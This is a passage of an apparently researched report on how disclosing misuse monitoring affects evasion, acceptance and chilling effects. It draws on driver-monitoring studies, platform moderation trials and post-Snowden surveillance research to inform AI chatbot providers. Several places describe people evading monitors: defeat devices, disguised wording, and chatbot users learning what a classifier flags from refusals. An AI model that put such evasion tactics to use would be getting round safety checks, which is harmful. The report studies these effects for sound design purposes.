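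The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, which could explain part of the change. But other studies of partial automation found distraction too. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist. In a later Volvo study, one of three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* says the researchers couldn't tell whether software changes explained the differences between the groups.

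The Tesla drivers could learn the system's limits because it gave them repeated, fairly consistent feedback with little penalty. A chatbot user can similarly learn what a classifier flags from refusals that have no further consequences. Mueller and colleagues suggest making a system escalate faster for drivers who keep triggering it, but they haven't tested this.

### Do drivers accept a camera pointed at them?

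Drivers seem fairly willing to accept monitoring in principle. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 US drivers. A majority said they would be comfortable with each of three kinds of monitoring: a sensor in the steering wheel, a camera watching their hands and a camera watching their face. The most comfortable drivers tended to say they would feel safer if the car checked that they were using the feature properly.

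Based on the survey, IIHS suggests that explaining the safety reason for the camera may ease worries about privacy, but the survey didn't compare explanations. People who already trusted the technology could have been both more comfortable with the camera and more inclined to call it safe, whatever a carmaker told them.

In the same survey, drivers who wanted hands-free steering even though they expected it to be more stressful were the most accepting of every kind of monitoring. Yet some of them still intended to break the rule, saying they looked forward to hands-free steering because it would give them more opportunity to do other things while driving.

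People who drive for a living are much less accepting of monitoring. In a 2023 report by the American Transportation Research Institute, 650 truck drivers who worked with driver-facing cameras gave them an average approval rating of about 2.2 out of 10. The car owners were asked about a feature they might buy, whereas the truckers' employers had chosen the cameras and could use the footage to discipline them. The gap between the two groups doesn't show how much each of these differences matters. Formal consent is also weak evidence of acceptance, since drivers may have little choice. In 2021, Amazon's delivery drivers in the United States had to agree to cameras in their vans or lose the work.

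Some insurers have offered drivers a possible discount for accepting monitoring. Under these telematics policies, the insurer tracks how a driver brakes, accelerates or travels. Jin and Vasserman, in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied one such voluntary programme and estimated that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them. A discount that depends on the results also rewards safer driving, so the improvement can't be credited to the monitoring alone. The drivers had also volunteered, whereas if an AI provider offered a discount for accepting monitoring, the people planning misuse would be the most likely to refuse.

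Drivers may react very differently if they find out later that someone else was paid for their data. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused GM of misleading customers about Smart Driver, a feature GM had promoted as a way for them to assess their own driving. According to the regulator, GM sold the data to companies whose reports insurers used to set prices. GM's description of the feature left out this use, which cost some drivers money.

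Wording, payment, local processing and control over footage could each affect acceptance, but the existing evidence mostly doesn't separate their effects. Ford and Tesla, for example, present the camera as a safety feature in the same texts that promise to keep images in the car. Tesla also lets owners choose whether to share clips. A carmaker could find out which of these matters by showing similar drivers the same camera and changing one promise at a time. It would also have to keep those promises, so the test would cost more than a survey about wording.

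### Defeat devices

Some drivers buy products to deceive the monitoring. In June 2018 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered the company that made one such product, Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it to American drivers. The company had said it was for track use, but NHTSA considered it a danger on public roads. The order confirms that such products had a market, but doesn't show how many drivers used them.

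Mueller and colleagues measured a milder form of the same behaviour. In about 3% of alerts, drivers satisfied the steering sensor without using their hands. A car would have logged each of these as a correct response, and the researchers could tell that the drivers' hands weren't involved only because they had cameras in the cabin.

Regulators have also pressed carmakers to improve the monitoring itself. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the alerts more prominent and added further checks. Because the update changed the system as well as the messages, any effect on drivers can't be attributed to wording alone.

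The carmakers' own claims don't establish whether framing affects evasion either. Ford says its data show that customers use BlueCruise safely and that they drove 88% more hands-free miles in the United States in 2025 than the year before, but the increase could simply reflect more cars with the system. Neither Ford's article nor GM's account of better driving habits gives a rate of evasion or compares the rate under two descriptions of monitoring. Terms such as "guardrail" and "gentle reminders" quite possibly make no difference to a driver who wants to read her phone.

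### The argument over a "kill switch"

In 2021, the US Congress passed a law directing NHTSA to require technology in new cars that can passively detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit" the car's operation. Supporters presented this as a way to stop drunk driving. Critics, including the Republican congressman Thomas Massie, called it a "kill switch", which became the best-known description.

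The phrase "kill switch" is partly fair, because the law does allow for a car that won't drive. A sober person wrongly judged drunk could be stranded, and even a very low error rate would affect many people across a country's daily journeys. But the phrase also suggests that the police or the government could turn off a car remotely, and the law doesn't require a remote control or give the police access to the system.

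The law also doesn't set detailed limits on how the data can be used, so people could assume the worst. Supporters could correct the claim about remote control, but they couldn't point to a finished system and explain exactly what it recorded, because NHTSA had missed its November 2024 deadline and still hadn't written the standard. Carmakers will have at least two years to comply once the standard is final, so the requirement did not yet bind them in late 2026.

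The European Union has made more progress with a more modest requirement. Its 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers but don't have to stop the car. The last deadline, for distraction warnings in every new car, fell in July 2026. The regulation also forbids making the data available to third parties and requires that it be deleted immediately after processing.

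Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, a manual page for the Dutch market, describes a warning that drivers can switch off but that comes back on at the start of the next drive. Drivers annoyed by false alarms can therefore silence them lawfully, which gives them less reason to buy a device that would do so permanently, although nobody has measured whether the option reduces evasion.

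## Do explained rules and penalties change behaviour on online platforms?

Carmakers haven't published tests of whether their descriptions of monitoring affect evasion. Social media companies and outside researchers have run large trials of rules, prompts and warnings, which come closer to testing this. Most of the messages improved behaviour slightly. A prompt on Twitter (now X) reduced offensive replies by about 6%, and a warning about suspension reduced hateful language there by about 10% for a week. However, the studies counted only violations that software or moderators caught, so users who disguised their violations well could appear to have improved.

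### Rules shown before people post

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a randomised trial in r/science, a Reddit community with 13.5 million subscribers. For 29 days, a message stating the rules appeared at the top of some discussions but not others. The trial covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments from people who had never commented there before.

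The message listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes the message's last line: "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." Newcomers learned about the rules and the scale of enforcement together, so the trial can't show which mattered more.

Without the message, 52.5% of newcomers' comments followed the rules. The message raised that share by about eight percentage points, but it also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%. If a set of discussions would normally attract 100 newcomer comments, moderators would remove about 47 of them. With the message, there would be 170 comments, and moderators would remove about 66. The number of acceptable comments would nearly double, but a moderator who counted only removals would think the message had made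 things worse.

Matias couldn't tell whether individual people behaved better or whether the message attracted people who were already inclined to follow the rules.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) tested a feature that shows people rules while they are writing. The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 Reddit users in 33 communities to write with or without it. If a community required every title to end with a question mark, for example, the software pointed out a missing one and could refuse the post until the writer added it.

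People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts than people without it, but had 5.8% more posts still up after three days. That works out to each submitted post being roughly a fifth more likely to stay up. The feature helped newcomers and experienced users about equally. Because the software could also block a post, the improvement can't be credited to the explanation alone.

General appeals to behave well may do less. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed people one of seven messages as they entered a simulated social media feed. One message, for example, asked them to think about what others approve of. None of the messages significantly changed how much the 4,081 participants engaged with harmful content. The comparison with Reddit is loose because the feed was simulated, but these participants also had no specific mistake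 to correct.

### A prompt to reconsider an offensive reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week randomised trial with 219,052 Twitter users who had written a reply that software classed as offensive. Half of them saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply before posting it. They could then send, edit or delete it.

Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, while their total number of replies didn't change significantly. The second result is some evidence against a chilling effect, but a small one could have gone undetected. Offensive replies made up about 3% of all replies, so a similar loss of legitimate replies on one sensitive subject would hardly have affected the total.

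People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, deleted 9% and edited 22%. Katsaros and colleagues examined 100 of the edited replies and found that 37 had become milder, 3 had become more offensive, and 18 had only had a swear word disguised. If that sample was typical, about 8% of prompts led to a milder reply and 4% to a disguised one. The researchers measured the trial's results with the same software that triggered the prompts, so some disguised replies may have counted towards the 6.4% reduction.

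The trial also shows why a control group matters. About 64% of prompted users never wrote a second offensive reply during the six weeks, compared with 62% of users who saw no prompts, so the first figure alone would have made the prompts look more effective than they were. The evaluation of Pornhub's warnings had no control group.

People who went on to trigger five or more prompts deleted their first prompted reply about 11% of the time, as often as people who triggered only one. But users became more likely to send their reply unchanged with each further prompt.

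### Explanations and warnings after a removal

Many users don't know why their posts were removed. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Some of the others may have understood the reason but disagreed with it, and an explanation is unlikely to satisfy them.

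Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. This association doesn't establish that explanations changed behaviour, because moderators may have made more effort to explain removals to people who seemed to mean well.

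A study of Facebook comments provides stronger causal evidence. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from the default view without telling the commenter. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are very similar, so comparing the commenters' later behaviour comes close to a randomised trial.

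In the week after Facebook deleted a comment of theirs, first-time offenders had 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted than they otherwise would have had. People whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23, so the reduction was about half. Deletion also made people comment less, but this effect faded within a few weeks, while the fall in violations lasted for at least 28 days. Repeat offenders improved by a similar amount, although Facebook had also suspended them for a day. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

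The warning could plausibly explain why deletion and hiding had different effects. But Facebook always sent a warning with a deletion, so the study can't separate their effects. A person might also notice that their comment had disappeared and draw the same conclusion without a warning. The result applies only to comments near the threshold, so someone who posts an unmistakable threat may react differently.

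Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, argue that informing authors is what changes their behaviour. They ran two randomised trials of 100,000 users each on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. The second reduced participants' views of offensive posts by 95%, but neither trial significantly changed how much offensive content participants wrote.

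These trials are weaker support for the argument than they appear. Nextdoor filtered what participants saw, so the trials tested whether people write fewer offensive comments when they read fewer. They didn't test how authors behave when their own comments are hidden from everyone. Offensive comments were also so rare that, by a rough calculation, the trials could have failed to detect a one-third drop in them. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the same filter with a notice to the author.

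The EU now requires large platforms to give users a statement of reasons when removing or demoting their content, but published evaluations of whether these statements change behaviour are hard to find. The nearest recent evidence is again from Reddit, where *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) studied 11.8 million removal explanations from 2021 to 2025. People were more likely to keep posting without further removals after an explanation from a bot than after one from a human moderator. They were most likely to withdraw when the explanation came from a shared "modteam" account.

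This seems to conflict with the workplace experiments in which people disliked monitoring by software. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated removal less personally, and the bots' advantage appeared for every kind of violation. But nobody assigned cases to bots and humans at random, and moderators may have kept the more contentious cases for themselves. A Reddit user also has much less to lose from a removed post than an employee has from a bad evaluation.

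### Warnings before a suspension

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether people would change their language after learning that Twitter had suspended someone they followed. In 2020 they identified 4,327 users who regularly used hateful words and followed a suspended account, and randomly assigned them to receive one of six public warnings or none. The warnings came from accounts the researchers had created, each with about 100 followers.

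A warning reduced the hateful share of a person's tweets by 0.7 percentage points in the following week, from an average of about 7%. For someone who posted eight tweets a day, that would be about 0.4 fewer hateful tweets a week. The improvement had disappeared a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021).

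The six messages differed in how legitimate or credible they made the threat of suspension seem, or how much they suggested users would lose. The most effective one began, "I understand that you have every right to express yourself", before mentioning suspension. It reduced hateful language by 15% to 20%, while the messages that stressed what users would lose had the least effect. But these differences could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that a polite warning works better than a harsh one.

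No version of the warning made people more hateful, which is evidence against the idea that warnings backfire. Yildirim and colleagues caution that an official warning from Twitter might provoke more resentment than one from a stranger. They also suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than frightening them. The sample was also lopsided, because 1,889 of the 4,327 people followed the same suspended account.

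### Coded words

People can also respond to enforcement by changing their wording. *Thyghgapp*, a study of 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014, found that after Instagram restricted searches for tags that promoted eating disorders, altered spellings of the tags spread. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts with these spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community.

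The evidence doesn't establish the claim in the university's headline that banning words "makes it worse", because the most committed members may have been the most willing to adopt new spellings. It also doesn't show that Instagram should have left the tags alone. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared eating-disorder discussions on three platforms and found that weaker moderation, as on Twitter, let groups form that amplified pro-anorexia messages. One of the Instagram researchers suggested keeping the tags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help, much as Google does with its warnings.

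Coded vocabulary is still common in harmful material. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found it in at least 11% of 1,755 potentially harmful videos that the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai had recommended to teenagers. The researchers counted only the terms they recognised, so the true share is probably higher.

Many people who use coded words are not hiding anything harmful. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who worry that TikTok will suppress a video for containing a word such as "lesbian" or "dead". Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators said they altered words to avoid moderation they considered unjustified, and complained that the moderation was random and inaccurate and ignored context.

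Some journalists also disguise words to keep their reporting available. In the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, a staff member at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle said that TikTok sometimes flagged the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately, so her team disguises some words.

These creators and journalists are doing work that isn't forbidden, so their behaviour is closer to a chilling effect than to evasion. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, found that coded words helped creators avoid penalties but often made it harder to produce good videos. If an AI provider treated unusual wording as a sign of bad intent, it could flag a health educator who had learned on TikTok to avoid the word "suicide".

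### Hidden limits and unclear rules

Creators also fear shadowbanning, in which a platform secretly shows their posts to fewer people. Platforms make some posts less visible without telling the author, as Facebook did with comments, but companies have often denied shadowbanning. A creator whose video gets 200 views instead of her usual 2,000 can't tell whether TikTok has limited it or people weren't interested.

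Suppose a creator blames a word in her caption for a video's poor performance and disguises the word next time. If the next video does well, she will probably credit the new spelling, even if it made no difference, and if it does badly, she can blame another word. Without a notice from the platform, neither result gives her a good reason to drop her theory. The engineers who suspected that Anthropic's hidden safeguard was weakening their answers had the same difficulty testing their suspicion.

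Vague rules probably encourage this kind of superstition, but no published experiment appears to have compared how often legitimate users change their wording under vague and clear rules. The TikTok interviews can't test this either, because everyone interviewed already used coded words and there was no comparison group under clearer rules.

The interviews suggest that clearer rules would solve only part of the problem. A clear rule could correct a new creator who avoids the word "dead" because she thinks TikTok forbids it. But a journalist at Deutsche Welle may know that the rules allow reporting on extremism and still expect the software to misclassify it. Steen and colleagues' participants mainly complained about this kind of error. To reassure them, TikTok would need to make fewer mistakes, tell people when it has limited a video and correct errors quickly.

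### Do explanations help people who want to break the rules?

Platforms often refuse to explain how their systems rank or suppress posts, because spammers and scammers could use the information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls this "a weird argument", noting that security engineers try to build systems that remain safe even when an attacker understands them.

The comparison with security is only partly fair. Designers can publish how a well-designed encryption system works because its safety depends on a secret key. A classifier has no equivalent key, so a platform has reason to keep the details of detection secret, but it can still tell people which rule they broke.

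The platform studies can't show how many people use an explanation to adapt, because of who was sampled and what was counted.

| Study | People sampled | When a disguised violation would count as an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Matias | Newcomers to a science forum | If moderators missed it |
| Post Guidance trial | People writing posts in 33 Reddit communities | If nobody removed it within three days |
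| Katsaros and colleagues | People who had just written an offensive reply | If it scored below the software's threshold |
| Facebook study | People whose comments scored near a threshold for violent content | If Facebook neither hid nor deleted it |
| Yildirim and colleagues | Regular users of hateful words | If it avoided the words on the researchers' list |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly people with account or formatting problems | If moderators didn't remove it |

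The case for explanations is strongest when users break rules by mistake. Of the removals that Zhou and colleagues could classify, about three quarters concerned accounts or formatting, such as an account that was too new or a post in the wrong format. Only about 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. If a user leaves out a question mark, explaining the rule in full can't help them evade it, because adding the question mark both passes the software's check and follows the rule.

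A user can get harmful content past a filter by removing the word that triggered it and keeping the threat. Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations in harmful-content cases than in cases about accounts. They interpret this as resentment at being lectured, but moderators may also have written more to people who were already causing trouble. Most users in every category had no further removals, so these differences concern a small minority.

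The edited Twitter replies give the most direct comparison between honest revision and disguise. People made their replies milder about twice as often as they disguised a swear word. Everyone in that sample had written something offensive, but perhaps in a moment of anger. Disguise could be much more common, relative to honest revision, among people who had planned a fraud.

Telling users which rule they broke therefore seems worthwhile, even though a few people will misuse the information. An AI provider could test how much detail to give by extending the randomised trial of warnings suggested earlier, giving some users a short reason and others a detailed one.

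### From public posts to private chats

Some of these effects depend on other people being present. When Facebook deleted a comment in a thread with 20 or fewer comments, other participants broke the rules less often too, although they saw no sign of the deletion. This was probably because they had less to argue with. Deleting an answer in a private chat can't have this effect, because no other users are in the conversation.

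People also learn from watching moderators correct others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), which covered 85.5 million posts in two Reddit communities, found that people who saw explanations of why other users' posts were removed later posted more. Chatbot users never see one another's warnings, so an AI provider would have to publish examples for them to learn this way. The people who read those examples would probably not be the ones who need them most.

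The Twitter experiments also depended on people interacting in public. The prompt to reconsider reached people who were about to insult someone, perhaps often in anger. A person asking a chatbot to write a phishing email is less likely to be angry, so a similar prompt may have less effect. The suspension warnings were public and named an account that the person followed. Yildirim and colleagues doubt that a warning about a stranger would work as well, and a chatbot provider could hardly name a real banned user.

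Yildirim and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings worked better on people with more followers, even though these people would lose a larger audience if suspended. Chatbot users have no followers to lose, but they might lose months of saved conversations and work.

A notice about monitoring can also surprise people more in a chatbot conversation than on a public forum. People who comment on r/science want their comments to be read, and moderators are among the readers, whereas someone who tells a chatbot about her depression may have assumed that nobody would read it.

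## Do legitimate users trust a service less, or say less, once they know?

A woman who confides in a chatbot about her depression and then learns that the company monitors conversations might trust the company less but keep talking, or she might trust it as much as before but leave out the worst parts. No published experiment appears to have measured either reaction in chatbot users shown a notice about misuse monitoring. Research on related questions suggests most people would keep using the service, but some would avoid subjects that could get them into legal trouble. Their trust would depend largely on whether the notice told them something they object to.

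### What people bring to chatbots

*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults used chatbots as of February, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. One in ten said they used one for emotional support. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) reports that 32% had used chatbots to look for health information in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some of these users wanted to diagnose themselves or understand their lab results, and nearly all found the answers helpful.

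DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that a third of chatbot users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it benefits when people worry about this.

Chatbot use therefore grew during a period that included the angry reaction to OpenAI's August 2025 post, but that growth is weak evidence that users accept monitoring. KFF found that people, particularly younger adults, asked chatbots partly because they had trouble affording or getting health care. Someone who can't pay for a doctor may dislike the monitoring and ask anyway. Growth from new users could also hide a decline in what existing users confide.

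### Does a good purpose reassure ChatGPT users?

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47% had asked ChatGPT about health, 27% had sought mental health support from it and 13% had asked it for legal guidance. The 82% figure doesn't measure how many people object to any particular use of the data.

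To learn what people object to, Tran and colleagues gave each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone else received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied seven details at random, including the recipient and the purpose. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 37.6.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the rating |
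|---|---|
| The purpose is fighting terrorism, not improving users' experience | −1.4, could be chance |
| The purpose is studying AI's risks to society, not improving users' experience | +0.4, could be chance |
| The user knows about the collection, but nobody asked her permission | −0.4, could be chance |
| Nobody tells the user | −4.2 |
| Identifying details stay in the conversations | −2.0 |

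Respondents rated sharing almost as highly when people were told about it as when they were asked for permission, and clearly lower when people were not told. But four points is a small difference when the average rating is 12 points below neutral, so in these scenarios openness made sharing slightly less objectionable but not acceptable.

None of the eight purposes was a provider checking its own users' chats for misuse. The closest was fighting terrorism, and the data suggest that this purpose added at most about one point. A provider therefore shouldn't expect much from the word "safety" alone. The stated purpose seemed to matter more in workplaces, though. Respondents may also not have weighed all seven factors by their thirtieth scenario, and people may mind less when a company examines chats it already holds than when it passes them on.

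### A control that revealed a threat

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, studied 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls, imagining a chatbot with one control at a time. People responded best to being able to delete their conversations or their whole account. They rated an option to keep their chats out of model training as the least protective.

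The training option made many people aware of a danger they hadn't considered, and some doubted that the switch would work. A reassurance can therefore alert people to a risk. For example, a company that writes "Staff read only flagged chats" may be telling a user for the first time that staff read chats. Kwesi and colleagues compared every control with the delete button, however, so the study doesn't show that people felt less safe with the training option than they would have with no control.

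About one in six participants thought no control could really protect them. One doubted that deletion removes a company's own copy. That doubt is reasonable for flagged Claude chats, which Anthropic can keep after the user deletes them. Disclosing this exception weakens the promise of deletion, which users found most reassuring.

Another participant feared that being too honest about mental health "could lead to the police showing up at your house". OpenAI's exemption for self-harm cases can't reassure users who don't know about it.

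### What people leave out

The clearest accounts of people saying less come from interviews. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen had deliberately withheld details such as their name, age or health information. One said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't".

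Most participants were comfortable asking chatbots about subjects such as perimenopause, but six in states that ban abortion avoided asking about it because of the legal risk. Some in states where abortion is legal were wary too. One participant imagined that certain words and a Texas internet address might be enough to flag someone.

These people were guessing at what was being monitored. A notice that discloses only that flagging happens could confirm their fear. A provider that doesn't look for questions about abortion could correct that fear by saying so, although it couldn't promise that a court would never demand the records.

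Kaleva and colleagues chose participants for variety, so 15 out of 18 isn't an estimate for chatbot users in general. Interviews may also miss the most cautious people. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) drew on interviews with 19 ChatGPT users about their conversations, and one eligible person declined because of concerns about sharing sensitive data.

Saying less doesn't always leave users worse off. In an experiment with interview chatbots reported in *Disclose with Care* (2026), an AI-aided editing tool led people to replace names, places and other identifying details without reducing the substance of their answers. A woman asking about a miscarriage can leave out her name without making the answer worse, but leaving out how heavily she is bleeding could make it dangerous.

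Some people also say more than they would if they understood the rules. Kaleva and colleagues report that the 21 people interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) frequently misunderstood what protected their chats. For example, some assumed that the US health privacy law HIPAA applied. If an accurate notice makes such a person more careful, part of the change comes from correcting a misunderstanding rather than from a chilling effect.

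Knowing about a risk may matter less than a reminder at the right moment. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports that ten computer science students all named leaving out sensitive information as a way to protect themselves. They then did office-style tasks with a copy of ChatGPT in two sessions. In the first, eight showed no sign of protecting the personal data in the tasks. In the second, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send such data, and all ten became aware of the problem (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, 2026).

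The sample is tiny, and everyone saw the panel second, so practice may have contributed to the result. Still, the result suggests that describing monitoring in a privacy policy would change little of what people type, even if they read it, and that a notice beside the text box would be more likely to make them hold back.

### Two experiments with chatbot notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, asked 1,500 UK adults to talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no label, and a second saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI. The third saw the same label, a warning that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion, and a copy of its instructions.

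Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the full disclosure. The AI label probably made little difference because 98% of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI.

Of the people who received the full disclosure, 79.1% remembered it. Few monitoring notices would be remembered as well, because participants had to stay on the page for ten seconds and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. Memory is also unreliable, since 29.5% of the people who saw no label said they had seen one. A provider that asks users whether they remember its monitoring notice could badly overestimate how many read it.

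The full disclosure also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They didn't leave the chat sooner, and they wrote slightly more messages. But they had signed up for a study and had to complete two rounds of conversation, so the experiment can't show how many people would have left a real service.

In a second experiment, a notice changed people's opinions of a chatbot but not its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.

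The warning lowered trust slightly. On the measure it affected most, the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less than about 57% of the people who saw no label did. People who saw the warning also said they were less likely to use the chatbot again. But they were about as convinced as the others that they had been right in the conflict, and no more willing to repair the relationship.

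Neither notice mentioned monitoring, and neither team measured whether people held anything back. Still, monitoring notices probably also have more effect when they tell people something they didn't know. Tran and colleagues' participants already doubted, on average, that their chats would stay private, so telling people that monitoring exists might change little, while mentioning the police might change a great deal. The second experiment also shows that trust and behaviour don't always change together, so a survey that finds slightly lower trust after a monitoring notice wouldn't establish that people had begun to censor themselves.

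### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that showed how widely the US National Security Agency (NSA) monitored the internet. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked them. Millions learned of the surveillance at about the same time, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism, which are legal to read. The articles covered 48 topics, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that average monthly views over a 32-month period were 526,614 lower after the Snowden leaks, a fall of about 19.5%. That works out to a drop from roughly 2.7 million views a month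 to 2.2 million.

Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), from the institute where Penney was a fellow, reports a fall of nearly 30%. This larger figure seems to describe the immediate drop. Monthly figures in Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016) show that views fell from a peak of 3.0 million to 2.2 million within two months. But views had also been as low as 2.2 million earlier in the period, so part of the fall may have been a return from an unusual high.

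News could have produced such a peak. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have led people to read articles about terrorism shortly before the leaks. Penney says that chilling effects interact with events such as war. Two findings favour his explanation. Views were still below 2.5 million 14 months later, and traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive. The second finding is not decisive, because the most sensitive topics may also be the ones most affected by the news.

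*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) had a better comparison. It used Google data from eleven countries on 282 search terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. The less sensitive terms could then serve as a baseline for how searches were changing anyway.

US searches for terms likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by 2.2%, according to iBrattleboro's *Study Shows Drop In Searches For Certain Terms Post NSA Revelations*. Priceonomics reports a drop of roughly 10% in Google's search index for one group of terms. The size of the effect evidently depends on the terms and measures used, and both figures are well below Penney's.

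In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says she had suspected the leaks would have no effect, while her co-author, who ran an advocacy group, thought they might. Outside the United States, searches that might embarrass someone in front of family or an employer also fell. The NSA was unlikely to tell people's families about their searches, so the leaks may have caused a more general unease about being watched.

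*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* tracked web searches, browsing and the use of privacy tools from May 2013 to January 2014 and found that the public's privacy behaviour hardly changed. This needn't contradict the other two studies. A person may skip an article about explosives without installing a privacy tool, and a small fall in a few sensitive searches would hardly show in an average of all browsing.

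Even a small chilling effect could prevent more legitimate conversations than there are cases of misuse. In the earlier example, 100 of a million conversations are misuse. If 50,000 of the others concern sensitive subjects, a notice that reduced these by 2.2% would prevent 1,100 legitimate conversations, and one that reduced them by 19.5% would prevent 9,750. Preventing one poisoning could outweigh a great many unasked questions about chemistry, but some of the people who don't ask might be in danger.

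The effect on chatbot users could be smaller or larger than either percentage. The NSA secretly watched people for a government that could imprison them, whereas most chatbot users have little to fear from misuse monitoring. But a chat about feeling suicidal reveals far more than a visit to an encyclopedia page, so people may have more to hold back.

### Accepting surveillance and still going quiet

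*Under Surveillance* (Elizabeth Stoycheff, 2016) suggests that people who approve of monitoring are no less likely than others to change what they say. Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about US air strikes in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to respond to it. Some had first read a reminder that the government might be monitoring what they did online.

Among people who considered such surveillance justified, those who had read the reminder were less willing to speak up when they thought most Americans disagreed with them. The reminder didn't have this effect on people who considered the surveillance unjustified. A person can therefore accept monitoring and still say less because of it. An AI provider that asked users only whether they accept monitoring would miss this effect.

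The evidence is limited because participants only reported how they would respond to a fictional post. Stoycheff also studied whether people would voice unpopular opinions to an audience. A chatbot user has no audience to disagree with her, so embarrassment or fear of the consequences is more likely to make her hold back than fear of being in a minority.

### When does openness lower trust?

Marketing researchers have tested disclosures about personal data more directly. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) found that people minded an advertisement less when it relied on what they had done on the same website than when the information came from elsewhere. They also preferred companies to use information they had stated themselves rather than information the company had inferred.

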